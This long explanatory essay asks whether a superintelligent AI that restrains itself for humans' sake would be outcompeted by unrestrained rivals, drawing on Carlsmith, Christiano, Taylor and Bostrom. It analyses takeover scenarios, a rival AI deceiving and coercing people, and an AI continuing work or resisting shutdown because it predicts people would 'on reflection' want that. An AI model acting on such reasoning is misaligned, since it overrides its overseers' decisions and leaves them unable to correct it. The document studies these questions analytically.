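# Would a self-restraining superintelligence be outcompeted by unrestrained rivals?

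## What it would mean for a restrained superintelligence to be outcompeted

A self-restraining superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human, that leaves some resources and decisions to people even though it could take them. Writers on the long-term future have worried that such an AI wouldn't last. In its simplest form, the argument is that winning a competition takes power and restraint means giving power up, so a restrained AI will eventually lose to an unrestrained one.

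In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more general version of the argument. He said that power wins and that power is different from goodness, so an agent that passes up chances to trade goodness for power lowers its odds of winning. He warned that this was very abstract, and he declined to define "competition". The argument also doesn't show that a restrained AI would be outcompeted. Restraint may leave the AI weaker than it could have been but still stronger than everyone else, and even a weaker party sometimes keeps what it has.

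Societies can keep many practices that make them less competitive. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. These countries could probably make their economies more competitive by relaxing the rules, but they haven't been conquered for keeping them. Assadi doubts that this tolerance will last, for two reasons. First, people today live far above subsistence, which leaves them room for uncompetitive choices, and population growth could remove that room once economic growth reaches physical limits. Second, technology has changed so fast that competition has had little time to eliminate whatever is disadvantageous at any one level of it. If progress slows, competition may start to eliminate those practices again. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which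 competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A superintelligence that meant to restrain itself for millions of years would have to do so under those later, harsher conditions.

### Superintelligence and restraint

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, is an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgement and dealing with others. This definition covers only ability, so a superintelligence could have almost any goals.

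Restraint is an AI's standing choice to forgo resources, control or methods it could use, so that humans keep room to decide for themselves. For example, it might leave the Earth's land and sunlight to people, let them run their own courts and elections even if they run them badly, and refuse to manipulate anyone even where manipulation would work. The choice has to hold even when the AI would gain by breaking it. An AI isn't restraining itself if it is too weak to take over, or if it ignores people only because it has no present use for what they own.

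OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) states a present-day version of the ideal. It introduces a public description of how the company wants its models to behave and lists human agency among five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The description concerns today's models, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. According to one passage, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that privately works out what people "really" want, and acts on that, has put its own judgement in place of theirs. This helps define restraint for a superintelligence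 too. One that predicts our choices perfectly and carries them out before we make them may be generous, but it isn't restrained, because it has also replaced our judgement with its own.

### Four ways to lose

"Outcompeted" can mean any of four things:

- A rival destroys the AI.
- The AI survives with a negligible share of resources.
- The AI can no longer protect its humans.
- The AI holds its place, but only by dropping its restraint.

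When farming spread, foragers met several of these fates at once. Farming drew more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. According to Assadi, foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Those who migrated, often to land that farmers didn't want, kept their way of life on a shrinking share of the Earth. Those who took up farming may have kept their land and left many descendants, but they lost the foraging life. This was a real loss, since early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.

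The four outcomes can also occur separately for an AI. Suppose that a restrained AI ends up with 1% of the galaxies and holds them forever, while its rivals have the rest. Measured by share, it has lost badly. But a galaxy like the Milky Way contains more than a hundred billion stars, and humanity has so far needed only one. If the AI can guard its borders, the humans inside them can go on living as they choose for as long as the stars last. For them, 1% is clearly not "negligible", but someone who thinks that the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources put to good use would see losing the other 99% as close to losing everything.

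An AI might also control most of the resources in existence and still fail to protect its humans. Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" among the special weaknesses that good values may bring. An attacker could hurt such an AI without defeating it, just by getting a single engineered disease past its defences.

The easiest outcome to overlook is the one where the AI drops its restraint. Suppose an AI answers a rival's threat by taking over every factory, power station and government on Earth. It survives, its share of resources grows, and its humans are alive and well. This counts here as a complete defeat, because humans no longer decide anything, and the whole purpose of the restraint was to let them decide. Anybody tracking resources alone would score it as a win. Share of resources matters mainly as a means. A small share is dangerous if it leaves the AI unable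 to defend itself or its people, and otherwise it may be tolerable.

### What selection needs

Discussions of this subject borrow heavily from evolutionary biology, so it helps to know when the comparison is valid. Selection is the process by which variants that grow or spread faster come to make up more of a population. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect their rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Biologists still generally accept this summary, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), though some dispute how widely it applies, mostly over the role of chance changes in a population.

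Lewontin's wording required fitness itself to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this requirement is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects success after that. Only the trait has to pass from parent to offspring. Selection will therefore reduce restraint among AIs only if some AIs are more restrained than others, copies and successors tend to be about as restrained as the AIs they came from, and less restrained AIs tend to grow faster. If restraint did not slow growth, a population of AIs could evolve indefinitely without losing it.

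None of this depends on biology or scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one divides faster than the other, selection is under way. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, individuals of type A split in two every day, and those of type B every two days. If the two types start with equal numbers, after ten days A has multiplied by 1,024 and B by 32, so A makes up 97% of the total. B's share has fallen from 50% to 3%, even though no B has died and its numbers have grown. A restrained AI that grew a little more slowly than its rivals could likewise get richer every year while becoming less and less important.

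Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that selection of this sort could act on AIs. AI agents vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers adapt new systems from old ones, which serves as a form of inheritance. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace the others. This is a decent case that the conditions for selection can hold among AIs in general, but it leaves open the question that matters here, whether restraint is one of the traits that slow an AI's growth.

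Competition can also do damage without selection. Two AIs that never copy themselves or change have no inheritance and don't form a meaningful population. Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case, in which disease kills one type of individual faster than another and nobody reproduces, and concludes that such culling is part of natural selection but isn't enough by itself. Two unchanging AIs are even further from the textbook process, but they can still ruin each other. Each may build up weapons because the other does, when both would rather have spent the resources on something else. As Bostrom (2005) notes in *What is a Singleton?*, arms races are costly even when they don't end in war. An AI may therefore be harmed by an enemy or lose relative standing as others grow faster, and safety from one of these dangers doesn't guarantee safety from the other.

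### Three kinds of rival

The nearest rivals are other AIs from Earth, which other companies or governments would build, probably within a few years of the first and with much the same technology. The restrained AI's early lead matters most against these rivals.

A restrained superintelligence could also be outcompeted by its own altered copies and successors. An AI that wants to run on many machines, or around many stars, has to copy itself, and it will presumably want to improve itself too. Each copy or redesign could introduce value drift, a change in an agent's goals over time or between it and its copies and successors. Assadi describes how digital minds, which are easy to copy and modify, might evolve rapidly if nothing controlled the competition between them, losing whatever was no longer useful, as whales lost their feet. The evolutionary argument fits this case best, because copying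 provides the inheritance and redesign provides the variation.

Alien civilizations are the third kind of rival. Assadi sets them aside to keep his paper manageable, but he credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the whole problem recurs whenever civilizations from different planets meet. The restrained AI can't influence how the aliens began or count on a head start over them. The aliens may also have been through their own long race for territory, of the sort the economist Robin Hanson modelled in the 1990s.

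What Bostrom calls a singleton would deal with much of this at once. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom suggests the machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the rest to its inhabitants. Such a machine would come close to combining restraint with total power. By definition, a singleton has no rival on Earth that can threaten it, and it can stop its own copies from becoming rivals. But a world government isn't a singleton, on this definition, if alien civilizations or independent space colonies are within reach.

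Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that if unguided evolution tends to destroy what we care about, only a singleton could prevent that in the long run. If both claims are right, the survival of restraint may depend on whether a restrained AI can become a singleton and stay restrained. It isn't obvious that it can, because to rule out rivals on Earth it would have to stop people from building them, and what to build is one of the things people might most want to decide for themselves.

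### R and U

Suppose a restrained AI, R, and an unrestrained rival, U, are both superintelligences from Earth and begin with the same technology. R starts with 90% of usable resources (the energy, matter and machinery that an AI could put to work) and U with 10%. For the sake of its humans, R forgoes some of what it could take or do, while U forgoes nothing.

These shares are assumptions rather than forecasts. R's nine-to-one lead means that a poor start can't explain a loss, and it still leaves U with enough to grow from. U's goals stay open for now. It might want to turn the universe into paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal, or it might be what Carlsmith calls a locust, an agent that values only growing and spreading as fast as possible. With small changes, U can also represent the other rivals. It could be an altered copy that runs R's code with the restraint removed, or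 an alien civilization in a distant galaxy, although we learn very little from the 90:10 split in that case.

Whether U outcompetes R depends on the answers to these questions:

1. What does each kind of restraint cost R?
2. Can R copy U's strategies and keep its own goals?
3. If R grows more slowly than U, does its head start last?
4. Do R's copies and successors stay restrained?
5. Does the race to settle space favour those who hold nothing back?
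6. What happens if R meets aliens who expand without limit?
7. Can R defend the territory it has settled?
8. Can R and its rivals make agreements that limit the competition, and keep them?

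## What each kind of restraint costs

A superintelligence could restrain itself in at least five ways. It could reserve places for people, wait for their consent before it acts, grow more slowly than it could, refuse certain methods such as deception, and protect human bodies, which are much easier to damage than its own machines. R does all five to some degree. Some of these restraints put R at almost no disadvantage, while others could erase its nine-to-one lead over U within a few years.

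Carlsmith separates disadvantages of this kind from a better-known one, the extra difficulty of building an AI that has good goals. Goodness may be harder to measure than clicks, for example, and so harder to train for. Even without that difficulty, an AI with good goals would still be at a disadvantage because of what those goals contain, such as a rule against lying. R already has the goals its designers wanted, so only the content of those goals puts it at a disadvantage.

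### Four types of cost

Restraint can set R back in four ways:

- **A one-off loss.** R gives something up once and afterwards grows as fast as U.
- **A fixed share.** R permanently does without the same percentage of whatever it has.
- **A compounding loss.** R grows more slowly than U, so it falls further behind every year.
- **A weak point.** R loses nothing until an enemy takes advantage.

Whether a restraint slows R's growth relative to U matters more than how much R gives up at the start. If R gives 30 of its 90 units of resources to people and both AIs then grow at the same rate, R's lead drops from 9:1 to 6:1 and stays there. If R instead gives nothing away but loses 1% a year relative to U, its lead is still 8.91:1 after a year. But the two are level after about 220 years, and U leads by 9:1 after about 440.

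Giving up a fixed share of resources can cause a compounding loss. If R gives up 1% of what it would have consumed, it loses only that 1%. If the 1% comes out of what R would have reinvested, R grows 1% more slowly. By the time U's resources have doubled a hundred times, R's have doubled ninety-nine times, and R has half of what it would otherwise have had.

A percentage can't describe the damage a weak point can do. R might own nearly everything and still lose because of a single weak point, or it might have the same weak point for a billion years without harm, depending on whether a rival knows about it and can exploit it.

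### Reserving places for people

The simplest restraint is to leave the Earth alone. An AI maximizing its energy supply might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that catches nearly all the Sun's light. R would have to leave a gap in the swarm to keep the Earth lit.

The size of the gap follows from the Earth's radius, r = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, and its distance from the Sun, d = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πr². At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

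πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

The share shrinks as R spreads. If R collected the light of all the galaxy's 10¹¹ or so stars, and they shone about as brightly as the Sun, the gap would reduce its income by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻²¹. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) extends the comparison to the reachable universe, the roughly 20 billion galaxies that a ship leaving now could still reach, given cosmic expansion and the speed of light. Ord puts the sunlight falling on the Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the starlight of the whole reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which makes the Earth's share about 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

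Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. He was replying to people who had concluded from numbers like these that any superintelligence would leave Earth alone. He compared asking for a gap in the swarm to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77.18. Most of the debate that followed was about motives, especially whether an AI might care slightly about people or gain from trading with them. R cares about people by definition, so only the size of the loss matters here.

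Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, corrected the estimated sacrifice in both directions. One pointed out that an AI would own much more than the Sun, so the gap would take up a share of its resources smaller by a factor of 10²⁰ or so, which matches Ord's figures. Another noticed that a gap wouldn't be enough, because the collectors would give off the energy they absorbed as infrared. The Earth would receive its usual sunlight and about as much heat again from the swarm. The sky might look normal to the naked eye, but twice the heat would warm the planet by something like 50°C, so R would have to shield the Earth or point the waste heat elsewhere.

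A third reader argued that energy is most valuable at the beginning, because an AI with more of it could launch more probes sooner and settle more star systems before cosmic expansion carried them out of reach. This correction matters most, because it means that giving up sunlight delays the AI's growth. Suppose that R leaves 10 of its 90 units untouched on the Earth and that the resources it does use double every year. It starts with 80 units, needs about two months to reach 90, and stays two months behind where it would have been.

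Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) roughly estimates this delay for AIs that have seized power and are expanding industry fast enough to boil the oceans. Keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would probably lose the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, with the delay accounting for the largest part of that loss. Moving people into shelters would lose them less, and scanning people's brains and running them as software would lose them less still, perhaps a trillionth. But R can't just pick the option that loses the least, since moving eight billion people into shelters without asking them would break its restraint.

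People might also ask for more than the Earth. In a comment on *On Eating the Sun*, a post about dismantling the Sun, one reader argued that under any vaguely democratic system most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that the Sun would probably stay where it is. If people reserved the whole solar system, R would eventually be giving up one star in 10¹¹, but at the start it would be giving up nearly everything within reach, because the next star is more than four light-years away. Redwood Research treats this situation as an exception to its view that keeping people alive is a small sacrifice. The sacrifice may stop being small when several AIs are racing to industrialise and can't coordinate, since a short delay can then make one of them lose a large part of its share.

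### Waiting for consent

Suppose U doesn't exist and R won't settle anything beyond Earth until humanity agrees. While people deliberate, the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach.

Ord calculates that the reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year, on a scale that factors out the expansion of space. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. The loss is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

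By deliberating for a thousand years, R would lose only one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. Ord finds that a delay of 50 million years loses 1% of it, and a delay of a billion years loses about 20%. After 10 billion years about 80% is gone, and after 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group can still be reached. These proportions hardly change with the speed of the ships, as long as they travel at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

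The EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom's term for the value lost by delay, gives a cruder argument with a similar result. Its argument is that the universe is around 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. Ord's figure is twice that, which is close given that the entry's estimate uses only the age of the universe.

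Ord notes that a year's delay would be justified if it raised the chance of reaching launch safely, or the ships' speed, by just one part in 5 billion. The ships' speed matters far more than when they leave. A ship at half the speed reaches half as far in every direction, so halving R's top speed would lose seven-eighths of the galaxies, more than waiting 10 billion years would.

The starlight that goes to waste in the meantime is a small part of the energy available if R can get energy from matter falling into black holes, or from a process nearly as efficient. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

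Ord's figures depend on dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeping a constant density. If the density rose over time, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and R might have much less time. If the density fell fast enough, there would be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. Measurements are consistent with a constant density but don't yet rule out the alternatives. How much R loses by waiting also depends on its preferences. If it cared much more about this century than the next, even a short wait would be a large loss to it.

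R can lose far more by waiting if U is competing with it. If U doubles its resources every year while R's stay constant, U catches up in a little over three years. Cosmic expansion would put about ten galaxies out of reach in that time, but U could then compete for half of the rest. Expanding aliens could also increase the loss from delay.

How often R has to ask also matters. A single wait is a one-time loss, however large. If R instead stops for one month in every twelve to consult people about its next steps, it grows for eleven months while U grows for twelve. With resources that double every year of uninterrupted growth, R falls a full doubling behind every twelve years, and U catches up after thirty-eight years. R could avoid this by asking for a general permission once, but people would then have less say over everything that came later. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty about thinking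 things over, arguing that agents that are less reflective or cautious may have a competitive advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

### Growing more slowly

R might limit its own growth for people's sake. Factories that doubled in number every few months would overheat the planet. Even if they didn't, people could hardly run their own affairs in a world that changed completely between elections.

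Growing slowly is the clearest case of a compounding loss, but how much R loses depends on where the limit applies. If R grows slowly on the Earth and at full speed on the asteroids, it loses roughly what it would have lost by reserving the Earth, and it loses that only once. If people want R itself to stay small, perhaps because they don't trust anything that large, R has to grow slowly everywhere and will fall further behind U for as long as there is room to grow.

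Restraint may slow R's growth even if nobody chooses slower growth. R has to check that its copies and successors are still restrained, which takes time and computing power. Carlsmith points out that an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can skip this checking. If R spends the same fraction of its resources on checking every new generation, the loss compounds.

### Refusing certain methods

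R won't deceive people, coerce them or strike first. Carlsmith gives the example of a paperclip maximizer that is willing to lie, cheat and steal, competing against good agents that aren't. The good agents give up those options, and how much this disadvantages them depends on the situation.

If R refuses to deceive, it can't bluff about its strength or pretend to accept a deal it intends to break. It can still keep secrets, since declining to answer isn't lying, and a reputation for honesty might win it allies. But in a crisis, U's ability to misrepresent its strength could be decisive.

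Refusing to coerce people may be less of a disadvantage than it seems. Free economies have often done better than command economies, and if that holds generally, R loses little by leaving people free. Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on this record because it covers about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political systems. A harsher system that nobody has tried might be more competitive.

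Refusing to strike first could weaken R more than either of the other two restraints. With nine times U's resources, R might be able to destroy U at the outset. Because it won't, U can choose when any war starts and prepare for it. The refusal also makes the other restraints more dangerous. An AI that was slowly losing its lead could normally destroy its rival while it was still ahead, but R has ruled that out, so a small compounding loss has time to become a large one.

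Restraints can make each other worse in other ways too. Suppose that R needs a parliament's permission to build defences and can argue for them only honestly, while U floods the public debate with thousands of invented citizens who oppose them. Carlsmith suggests that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others. If the false case is more persuasive, permission may come too late or never. R could probably manage either restraint alone, but the combination lets U hold R back by deceiving the humans R answers to.

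### Protecting fragile people

Keeping people alive takes very little energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would be enough for everyone alive. That is about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food in fields takes much more energy, but the difference would barely affect R.

The people R protects are vulnerable because each has only one body, while R can keep spare copies of itself around many stars. U has nobody to protect. It can benefit without killing anyone, because a credible threat to the Earth would let it demand concessions. How much R would give up depends on how much it values its people, and may be billions of times the resources it uses to feed them. R can put more resources into the Earth's defences, but as long as it cares about the people there, U has a reason to look for a way through them.

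Spreading people out would help, but probably not much. Ord expects journeys between galaxies to take millions of years and to be particularly difficult for biological humans. If R insisted on carrying people in every ship, they would be a weak point and would also slow each stage of the journey, so R would fall further and further behind U. R would do better to send machines ahead and let people follow where they can.

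For R, the costs come out as follows:

| Restraint | Type of cost | Does it grow with time? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving the Earth or the solar system | One-off loss | No; it becomes a smaller share of R's resources as R expands |
| Reserving a percentage of everything R acquires | Fixed share | Only if it comes out of reinvestment, in which case it compounds |
| Waiting once for consent | One-off loss | Until the wait ends: by about 1 part in 5 billion a year with no rival, and much faster with U present |
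| Asking for consent at every step | Compounding loss | Yes |
| Growing more slowly on the Earth only | One-off loss | No |
| Growing more slowly everywhere | Compounding loss | Yes, for as long as there is room to grow |
| Refusing to deceive or coerce | Weak point | Only if U keeps gaining by these methods |
| Refusing to strike first | Weak point | Yes, if U is catching up |
| Protecting fragile people | Weak point | The upkeep stays small; the danger grows if weapons improve faster than defences |

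## Whether a restrained AI can copy its rivals' strategies

Giving up some resources needn't make R worse at gathering others. If R leaves the Earth to people but otherwise builds the same factories, machines and ships as U, the two should grow at the same rate, and R should keep its lead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a general version of this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and able to do as well as it does, so we might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving human purposes.

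The answer depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI does to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with about the same resources can do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence". The term comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. The cryptographer Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano in the comments, thought that "strategy matching" would be a better name. Christiano told him that he pictured the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival had used to find its strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

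R is as intelligent as U, so it could think of a surprise attack just as early. This matters when timing is decisive, because copying the attack only after seeing it would be too late.

Christiano believes the assumption mainly because most influence comes from resources, and gathering resources looks much the same whatever they are for. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and have the money paid into a different account. Some strategies depend on having allies, such as working mainly with people who share your values. A majority can copy these from a minority, but the reverse isn't always true. Other strategies may be impossible to copy. In a parliament with obscure rules, for example, some manoeuvres might help only one set of values, and the other side might have to replace the parliament.

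Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that we can basically act as if it were. Twenty-three readers estimated the probability that he was right, and their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. These readers chose to answer, so they may not be typical. They also had to allow for the possibility that humans can't build aligned AI at all, which Christiano considers the most important way for the assumption to fail. R is aligned by definition, so the assumption should be more likely to hold for R than for humans.

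### Taylor's symmetry argument

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, players compete for shares of a fixed prize. Each of n players chooses an action, and player i receives a share

sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) ≥ 0, with s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1,

where a₁ to aₙ are the actions and x is some fact about the world that the players may not know. The game is symmetric if exchanging two players' actions also exchanges their shares. The outcome then depends on what the players do and never on who they are.

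Suppose that R and U are playing a game like this for the universe. There are ten equal players, of which R controls nine and U controls one. The argument has four steps:

1. U chooses a policy, which may involve some randomness.
2. R splits into nine groups of U's size, and each group independently chooses its action by U's policy.
3. All ten groups are now following the same policy in a symmetric game, so each can expect the same share, whatever x turns out to be.
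4. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1/10, and R expects 9/10.

More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, for any whole number k greater than 1. R's 90% is the case where k is 10. R doesn't need to know x. If U bets on the wrong kind of power station, R's nine groups make the same bet, so they don't fall behind U.

The guarantee is weaker when the larger side doesn't divide evenly into groups of the rival's size. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players may not be able to get more than half the prize. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less common colour split the prize. Two of the players are partners, and one chooses red and the other blue. If the other three all choose the same colour, the partner who chose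 the other colour wins everything. If they divide two to one, one of them splits the prize with one of the partners. So three-fifths of the players can get at most half the prize. R avoids this problem because 90 divides evenly by 10.

A side with fewer than half the players has no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. A majority can secretly agree on a random number and take nearly everything. R could do this to U at the start, but if R fell below half, U might be able to do it to R.

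Taylor notes that it's probably easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. This doesn't defeat the argument, because R's nine groups act independently and don't need to share secrets. A more serious problem is that R has to know something about U's policy, and a good move for U may be useless to R. If U mines the asteroid it is sitting on, R can't mine the same asteroid. R has to copy U's method of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor leaves open how R would do that. An AI as capable as U could presumably develop an equally good method of its own.

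R doesn't have to copy its rivals very well in a single contest. Suppose each side's share is proportional to what it gathers, and each of R's nine groups gathers half as much as U. R still gets 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or about 82%. A shortfall that recurs in every round of growth is far more dangerous to R.

### Flexible influence

Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to do with it. Money and energy are fairly flexible, but a factory that can make only paperclips isn't. U may not need flexibility, because it already knows what it wants. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they would gain little by copying a strategy that forced them to choose now. R needs flexibility more than most aligned AIs would, because its restraint is meant to leave these choices to people.

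Taylor's *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, an earlier post, explains how an AI can compete for a user who hasn't decided. Suppose that in ten years the Sun will turn either green or blue, and that each solar panel absorbs only one of these colours. If the user has no opinion about which it will be, and 60% of the panels that everyone buys absorb green, the AI spends 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue. A user who owns a tenth of all panels will then still produce a tenth of the energy whichever colour the Sun turns, though somebody who guessed correctly would do better.

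According to Taylor, the same method works for disagreements about how much the future matters, or which parts of the universe are best to settle. The AI has to estimate what its rivals are betting on and match the bet, but it doesn't have to find out who is right.

Matching works badly when gaining influence uses up something that people might later want. Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might use up resources humans valued to get resources it valued, and that an aligned AI might copy it before humans had worked out their goals. He then set this concern aside because Christiano meant the copying only for an interim period, before anyone had used most of the universe's resources. But the Earth is likely to be among the first things at risk. If R covered the forests with solar collectors, it would have more energy, but people who wanted forests would have fewer choices.

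### Where restraint gets in the way

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Three have little to do with restraint. One is failing to align AI in the first place. Another is that human values may change from one generation to the next, which R would allow anyway, since people are entitled to change their minds. The third is the strange possibility that civilizations like ours have much of their influence through simulations. The other eight arise from something R does for people.

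**Spending on the present.** R uses some of its resources to make people's lives better now, while U may put everything into long-term influence. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI with 1% of resources spends all of it on the future while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, so the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence. U starts with a larger share, so if R put only a tenth of its 90 units into the long-run contest, it would have 9 units against U's 10. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, and a majority might recover its loss by taxing savers. R can also avoid most of the loss, since people could live extremely well on far less than nine-tenths of its resources.

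**Scruples about methods.** Christiano worries more about an agent's preferences over how it gets resources than about its preferences over how it spends them. He thinks strong preferences about how to get resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous". R's refusal to deceive, coerce or strike first is this kind of preference, and refusing to strike first also rules out the most direct way of crushing U.

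Taylor's argument assumes a fixed prize, so it fails if one side can threaten to destroy the prize. Christiano imagines that agents with one set of values hold 99% of the world and agents with another set hold 1%. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy the threat, because it cares too much about what would be lost. If R gave in to such a threat, its share would fall from 90% to 50% even though U hadn't outgrown it. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, though he can imagine it being "a big deal".

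R is especially exposed because it protects people whom a plague could kill. But U may also have weak points. Christiano notes that values implemented in machines depend on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or lesser liability than human bodies. He also thinks that, in an extreme emergency, an AI could store the humans it protects and revive them later. R couldn't do this without their consent.

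**Recklessness.** An AI that doesn't mind a small chance of destroying everything can use productive technologies that a cautious one has to avoid. R is cautious for the sake of its people, so U could gain an advantage. Christiano doubts the advantage would be large, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause deliberately than by accident, but he says this depends on the technology and could change.

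**Persuasion.** If R's aim is to do what its people want, U can redirect R by changing what they want. R could prevent this by limiting people's contact with others to a few controlled settings, but people would hate it, and R would be deciding whom they could talk to. R can also argue back, but only honestly, and U could have an easier case to make. Christiano suggests that a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", might win more converts than a subtle one.

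Converts may bring resources. Christiano told Dai that he was particularly concerned about people handing theirs to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Suppose R gives people 30 of its 90 units to use as they please, and U persuades them to hand over all 30. U now has 40 units and R has 60, so R's nine-to-one lead has shrunk to three-to-two. R could have kept its lead by attaching conditions to the gift, but people would have had less control over resources that were supposed to be theirs.

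**Coordination and institutions.** Simple goals are easier to agree on, so several unaligned AIs might write down an explicit compromise between their goals and act as one, while people who hadn't decided what they wanted struggled to share anything. Christiano expects existing remedies to work fairly well, such as dividing what people produce, voting to block certain uses of it, or holding a lottery that gives all the influence to one winner. Human institutions could also drift towards whatever is easy to measure, because organisations with measurable goals might be more effective. Christiano worries less about this, since institutions are still much weaker than the people who run them. For R, both problems affect only the resources that people manage themselves, because R is a single AI and has no internal disagreements to settle, at least until it starts making copies.

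### Wei Dai's objection

Dai's main objection was to an AI that defers to its users. Christiano wanted his aligned AI to be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down. Dai saw a basic tension between corrigibility and long-run success. People make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and Dai argued that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them, especially when unaligned AIs are around to exploit them. For example, people can't ask their AI to use a good strategy if they don't understand it.

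He gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know that your opponent is taking better positions, but that doesn't help you find the right moves. You can keep up only by giving every decision to an AI of your own that plays directly to win.

Christiano replied that Dai had the wrong sort of wish in mind. Instead of saying "start a car company", the user might tell the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. Better still, the user might ask it to gain flexible influence that the user could use later. These wishes are short-term in that they concern what the AI does next, but an AI would need long-term planning to carry them out.

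Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using the narrow wishes to argue that the AI was safe and broader ones to argue that it was competitive. Christiano said that the narrow versions were steps in training, and that the finished AI would know as much as an unaligned AI about which resources were useful. It would act on people's short-term preferences "on reflection", by which he meant roughly what would really be better by their own standards, including a preference for staying in control.

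This answers much of the objection. People can benefit from a strategy without understanding it, just as shareholders can profit without understanding their company's engineering. If R's people tell it to protect their share of resources and keep them in charge, R can plan as far ahead as U does. In the chess game, the human would give up choosing the moves but could still stop the game.

The words "on reflection" cause more trouble. Another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that reflection would change people's minds about many things. Dai asked what would happen if somebody tried to shut the AI down and the AI concluded that, on reflection, this person would want it to keep running. Christiano replied that corrigibility wasn't the same as satisfying people's considered preferences, and that we might want to enforce it for robustness even where we wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

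R would have to accept that last suggestion. Suppose that people vote to stop work on a defence network, and R correctly predicts that after a year's thought they would regret the vote. Stopping gives U an opening, but if R continues, it replaces people's judgement with its own prediction of it and is no longer restrained. An AI that merely had good values could continue without violating them, so Dai's objection is stronger against R than against the AI that Christiano was defending.

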